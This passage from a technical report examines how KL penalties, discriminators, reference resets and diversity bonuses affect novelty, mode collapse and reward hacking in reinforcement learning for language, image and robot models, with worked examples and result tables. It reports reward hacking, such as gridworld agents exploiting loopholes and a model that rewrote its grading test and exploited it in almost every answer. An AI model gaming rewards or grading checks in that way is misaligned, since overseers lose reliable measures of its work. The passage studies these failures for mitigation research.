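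However, the formula understates the obstacle, because a generator can learn only from outputs it samples. At 1,024 answers per step, as in the training loop described earlier, sampling a one-in-a-billion answer once would take about a million steps. In practice, the generator has to reach that answer through a series of less unusual outputs, and the penalty opposes each of those moves unless the evaluator rewards it.

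### How a discriminator can accept something new

Real discriminators generalise by scoring a new output on the features it shares with their training examples. A new story or program can therefore score well, even though requiring an exact match to the dataset would rule out almost all of them.

A feature map makes this generalisation explicit. In the method of Damani and colleagues, the reference probability of a description z is the total probability of all the outputs that fit it:

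ρ(z) = Σ ρ(y), over all y with φ(y) = z

If the discriminator sees only a description of each story, a story that nobody has written can score well as long as its description fits some human stories. Suppose the description recorded only the tone, and 10% of human stories but half of the generated ones were ominous. An ideal discriminator would give ominous stories a score of 0.17 and all others 0.64, whatever their plots. In the bug-fixing task, the discriminator never received the generator's reasoning, so it did not penalise unusual reasoning.

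Giving the discriminator a coarser description of each output still restricts novelty in the features the description includes. A programmer might prefer a complete rewrite of a badly organised program, but a discriminator trained on small human edits would probably penalise it. Leaving edit size out of the description would permit this rewrite, but also the unnecessary ones that the discriminator was meant to prevent.

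### Whether any strength separates improvement from hacking

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, used four gridworlds with loopholes to test whether any regularisation strength is suitable. In Box Moving, for example, the agent should move a box upwards, but pressing one cell earns 5 points unrelated to the task.

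For each gridworld they trained three policies: a safe one in a version without the loophole, a hacking one on the observed reward, and an intended one on the true reward. The safe policy served as the reference. They then scored each policy by

observed return − λ · (divergence of its occupancy measure from the safe policy's)

For the intended policy to win, λ must be small enough that it beats the safe policy and large enough that it beats the hacking one. Suppose the safe, intended and hacking policies have observed returns of 10, 14 and 20, and divergences of 0, 2 and 4. The intended policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 2 and beats the hacking one only if λ is above 3, so no λ works. If the hacking policy's divergence were 8, any λ between 1 and 2 would work.

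The next table shows the share of ten training runs in which at least one value of λ worked. The researchers turned the agents' learned values into policies in two ways. Softmax makes higher-valued actions more likely, while ε-greedy usually takes the highest-valued action but chooses at random 5% of the time.

| Policy | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
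|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the 16 combinations, no strength worked in any run. Even where several runs each had a strength that worked, the same value might not have worked in all of them.

Opryshko and colleagues propose a rival method, and their test is demanding. They compared only three finished policies and trained none under the penalty, so an intermediate policy might have gained some true reward without hacking. The results also depend heavily on how they converted values into policies. The paper prints the condition for beating the hacking policy with its inequality reversed, but using the reversed version by mistake would normally have made suitable penalty strengths look more common.

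Laidlaw and colleagues got much better results with occupancy penalties in a similar tomato-watering gridworld. Their reference was a policy trained on the true reward with 10% random actions, so it was already close to the intended behaviour. The safe policies of Opryshko and colleagues came from a different version of each environment. A penalty works well when improvement requires moving less far from the reference than hacking does, and a developer may not know in advance whether this is the case.

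The rival method filters the experiences the agent learns from. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, it simulates a short period of training with that experience and another without it. It scores the two resulting policies with the agent's current reward and value estimates, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. On the four gridworlds and three simulated robots, the method did about as well as training on the true reward. But it needs initial data free of reward hacking, and it took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training on the robots. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the initial reward model also matched training on the true reward, so most of the tasks are weak tests of what the filter adds.

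### Slower learning

A counting experiment in *GARDO* helps to distinguish slow learning from a lack of novelty. The researchers trained versions of an image generator for 2,000 steps each to draw one to nine objects, then tested them on 10 and 11, which the original model almost never got right.

| Training | Accuracy, 1–9 objects | Accuracy, 10 objects | Accuracy, 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
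| Original model | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| No penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% | 18% |

The weaker penalty lowered performance by 21 percentage points on the numbers used in training but hardly lowered it on the new ones. The stronger penalty lowered it a lot on both. Because all the runs had the same length, the table can't show whether the penalised generators would eventually have caught up.

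Results on mathematics problems suggest that the loss in performance can last. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports a long training run in which a KL penalty with a β of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but left accuracy much lower than with the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how, as the generator moves away from its reference, the KL term can come to dominate the training loss and the updates shrink.

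### Whether KL-regularised training itself reduces variety

Training language models on automatic checks often raises their accuracy on a single attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *The Choice of Divergence*. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. Given 16 attempts at each, it has a 99.7% chance of solving that problem at least once. If training makes it always solve the first problem and never the second, its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 30% to 50%, but its average chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts falls from 99.7% to 50%.

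A KL penalty might seem to be the natural protection against this, but GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the penalised objective can itself favour a narrow range of outputs. For any two outputs a and b, the optimal generator satisfies

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

With a β of 0.001, an output that scores 0.01 higher than another becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to it. If the two rewards are equal, as they are for two correct answers under a pass-or-fail check, the ratio of their likelihoods stays at its reference value whatever β is. A correct solution that was 100 times rarer than another therefore stays 100 times rarer, even if the penalty is weakened.

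*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every output some probability, so does the optimal generator, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This result is compatible with the previous one, though their conclusions seem opposed, because an output with a probability of one in a million is still possible but very unlikely to appear among ten sampled answers.

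A real model may also be unable to represent the optimal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a small β then favours whichever achievable policy passes the check most often, however narrow it is. Suppose one policy uses many different solutions, passes 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1 from the reference. Another repeats a single solution, passes 99% of the time and has a KL divergence of 5. The narrow policy scores higher when β is below 0.01.

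Raising β doesn't necessarily restore lost variety. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions of KL during training and found that a larger β greatly reduced reverse KL, which the penalty measures, while forward KL fell much more slowly. Forward KL penalises omissions, so this pattern suggests that some kinds of output were still missing.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising the average reward, which a KL penalty only counteracts. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds in a theoretical model that variety declines continuously without the penalty. With the penalty, the generator keeps some of the base model's variety but has lower training accuracy, a trade-off that is worthwhile only if the base model is already capable. The formula for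 π* is consistent with both findings. The penalty slows the loss of variety, but a weak penalty can't offset even small differences in reward, and even a strong one can't make the generator more varied than its reference among equally good answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues therefore change the rewards. Their method raises the reward of a good but rare output by β times the logarithm of how much rarer it is than a common good one. This adds 4.6β for the solution that was 100 times rarer, and 20.7β for an output with a probability of one in a billion, which exactly cancels the penalty calculated earlier. The method increased variety without reducing quality in language models and in a molecule generator. However, it also cancels the penalty for rare outputs that the evaluator wrongly scores highly, so it works best with reliable evaluators.

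*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) trains the generator to spread its probability over each group of sampled answers according to their rewards. This can keep the generator producing several good answers, but it can't recover a kind of answer that the generator no longer samples.

Another option is to reward variety directly. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first trained models on either the more varied or the less varied groups of their own answers. Models trained on the more varied groups scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other subjects. The researchers then added a bonus for correct answers that differed from others in the group, which raised scores on other subjects by 3.2 points compared with GRPO.

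### Discriminators that help exploration

Staying near data can make exploration easier when rewards are rare. In *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, Kang, Jie and Feng (2018) trained simulated robots that received a reward only after moving forward a set distance. A robot that starts with random movements may never get that far, so it has nothing to learn from. The paper's method adds a discriminator reward for resembling a single demonstration by a poorly trained agent. The table compares the results with training on the simulator's original reward, which gives feedback at every step.

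| Robot | Demonstration | Trained with feedback at every step | Rare reward plus discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 794 | 3,571 | 3,652 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,828 | 4,463 | 4,771 |
| Walker2d | 1,701 | 6,717 | 7,687 |
| Humanoid | 2,800 | 9,575 | 9,823 |

The trained policies did far better than the demonstrations they began by imitating. Imitation alone never outperformed the demonstration, and training on the rare reward alone failed on every robot except HalfCheetah, where progress came late.

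In this report's notation, the discriminator's reward was −log(1 − D), which is never negative. A robot that left the demonstrated behaviour therefore lost a bonus but received no further penalty, and the task reward could make up for the loss. Orsini and colleagues found that this formula creates a bias towards staying upright. That bias could explain part of the gain for Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, but not for HalfCheetah, whose episodes don't end early.

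These experiments used an exact task reward, so the robots had no evaluator error to exploit. They show that a discriminator can lead a policy to useful behaviour it would not have found by chance.

A discriminator can also counter collapse, as it did with stories and chord progressions, because its score falls for anything that appears more often in the generator's output than in the data. However, it only restores variety that the data contains. If a generator has settled on two chords, the discriminator's score favours trying other chords from real songs over chords that no song contains.

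### Penalising only doubtful outputs

GARDO applies its KL penalty to only about 10% of the generated pictures, on the grounds that the rest have reliable scores and don't need it. To find the doubtful ones, it compares the training reward with two other reward models. Let w be the share of the batch that a picture beats according to one model. The uncertainty is

w for the training reward − average w for the other two models

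A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward, but only 30% and 40% on the two other rewards, has an uncertainty of 0.60. GARDO penalises the pictures with the highest uncertainty.

It also replaces the reference with a copy of the current generator whenever the KL divergence exceeds a threshold or a fixed number of steps has passed. It then multiplies above-average rewards by a measure of how much a picture differs from its nearest neighbour in the group. The experiment below rewarded pictures for showing the objects and arrangement described in the prompt. Training did not use HPSv3, a model of human preferences.

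| Training, 2,000 steps | Reward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty on every picture, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO kept the full gain in reward and avoided most of the damage. But the ordinary KL penalty did better on HPSv3 and on three of the other four quality metrics, and GARDO's HPSv3 score was below the original model's. The two generators also reached different rewards, so the ordinary penalty may look better partly because its generator had been optimised less. Two of the quality metrics were models that GARDO used to measure uncertainty, so they are less independent as tests of it. And if all three reward models overrate pictures with the same flaw, GARDO won't identify those pictures as doubtful.

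A penalty can also be stronger at some steps of generation than at others. Image generators settle the general kind of picture in their early steps and add detail in later ones. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* therefore proposes starting each picture mainly with the original model and finishing it mainly with the optimised one. The user can adjust the balance without retraining.

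### Moving the reference

*Scaling Up RL* recommends keeping the KL penalty for long training runs on reasoning tasks but periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the generator. Each replacement shrinks the penalty to zero and lets learning continue.

Resets also weaken the long-term constraint, so it gives no lasting protection against an error that the evaluator keeps making. If each round of training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the generator's probabilities by exp(r/β), so i rounds give the same result as a single round with a strength of β/i. In the earlier example of a reward model that overrates apologies, a β of 2 limits apologies to 12.5% of answers after one round, but they rise to 28% after two rounds and 74% after four.

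How the constraint is relaxed affects the result, even between methods that have the same optimum in theory. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared two such methods: resets, and a schedule that kept the original reference and reduced the penalty strength to β/i in round i. The schedule achieved a higher gold reward than a fixed β, and resets did better still. According to the paper, resets did better because a new reference holds the generator near the good region it found in the previous round, whereas a weaker penalty around the old reference does not.

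### Dropping the penalty

When a program can check answers, developers can do without a reward model, and some also leave out the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does both in mathematics. It checks final answers with a simple rule because reward models are prone to reward hacking. It drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point, which makes the restriction unnecessary. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from almost 0% to 50%, compared with 30% for a basic version of GRPO.

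This result doesn't show how much removing the penalty contributed, because the paper reports the separate effects of five other changes but not of that one. One of the five loosens another limit on novelty, GRPO's cap on how much each update can raise a token's probability, usually a factor of 1.2. Under that cap, a token with a probability of 0.9 can reach near-certainty in one update, while a token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012 and would need about 22 updates to reach 0.5. *DAPO* raises the cap to 1.28, which cuts this to about 16. Before the change, sampled answers to the same question became nearly identical.

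Whether it is safe to drop the penalty also depends on how outputs are checked. Replacing a reward model with a program is not enough to make unrestricted optimisation safe. When Damani and colleagues let a model rewrite the test that graded it, the model exploited the test in almost every answer.

### Labelling new outputs

Staying near the data also limits what developers can learn about their evaluator. In the straight-line example, measuring a design at x = 4, the edge of the data, would reveal an error of less than 3 points, while measuring one at x = 10 would reveal an error of 63. If a penalty keeps a kind of answer to one in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 answers for people to rate has only about a 10% chance of including one.

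Developers who can make new measurements can therefore let the generator explore more widely when choosing what to measure than when choosing what to release. This fits the earlier results with 128 proposals, but it is not an option when measuring is itself dangerous.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied what happens when developers repeatedly collect new ratings, retrain the reward model and optimise the generator again. Overoptimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, though the gains became smaller. Generators that had exploited the reward model in an early round often failed to recover, even after the reward model had improved. Restarting from the base model in every round was more reliable, but it limited how far the generator could build on earlier rounds.
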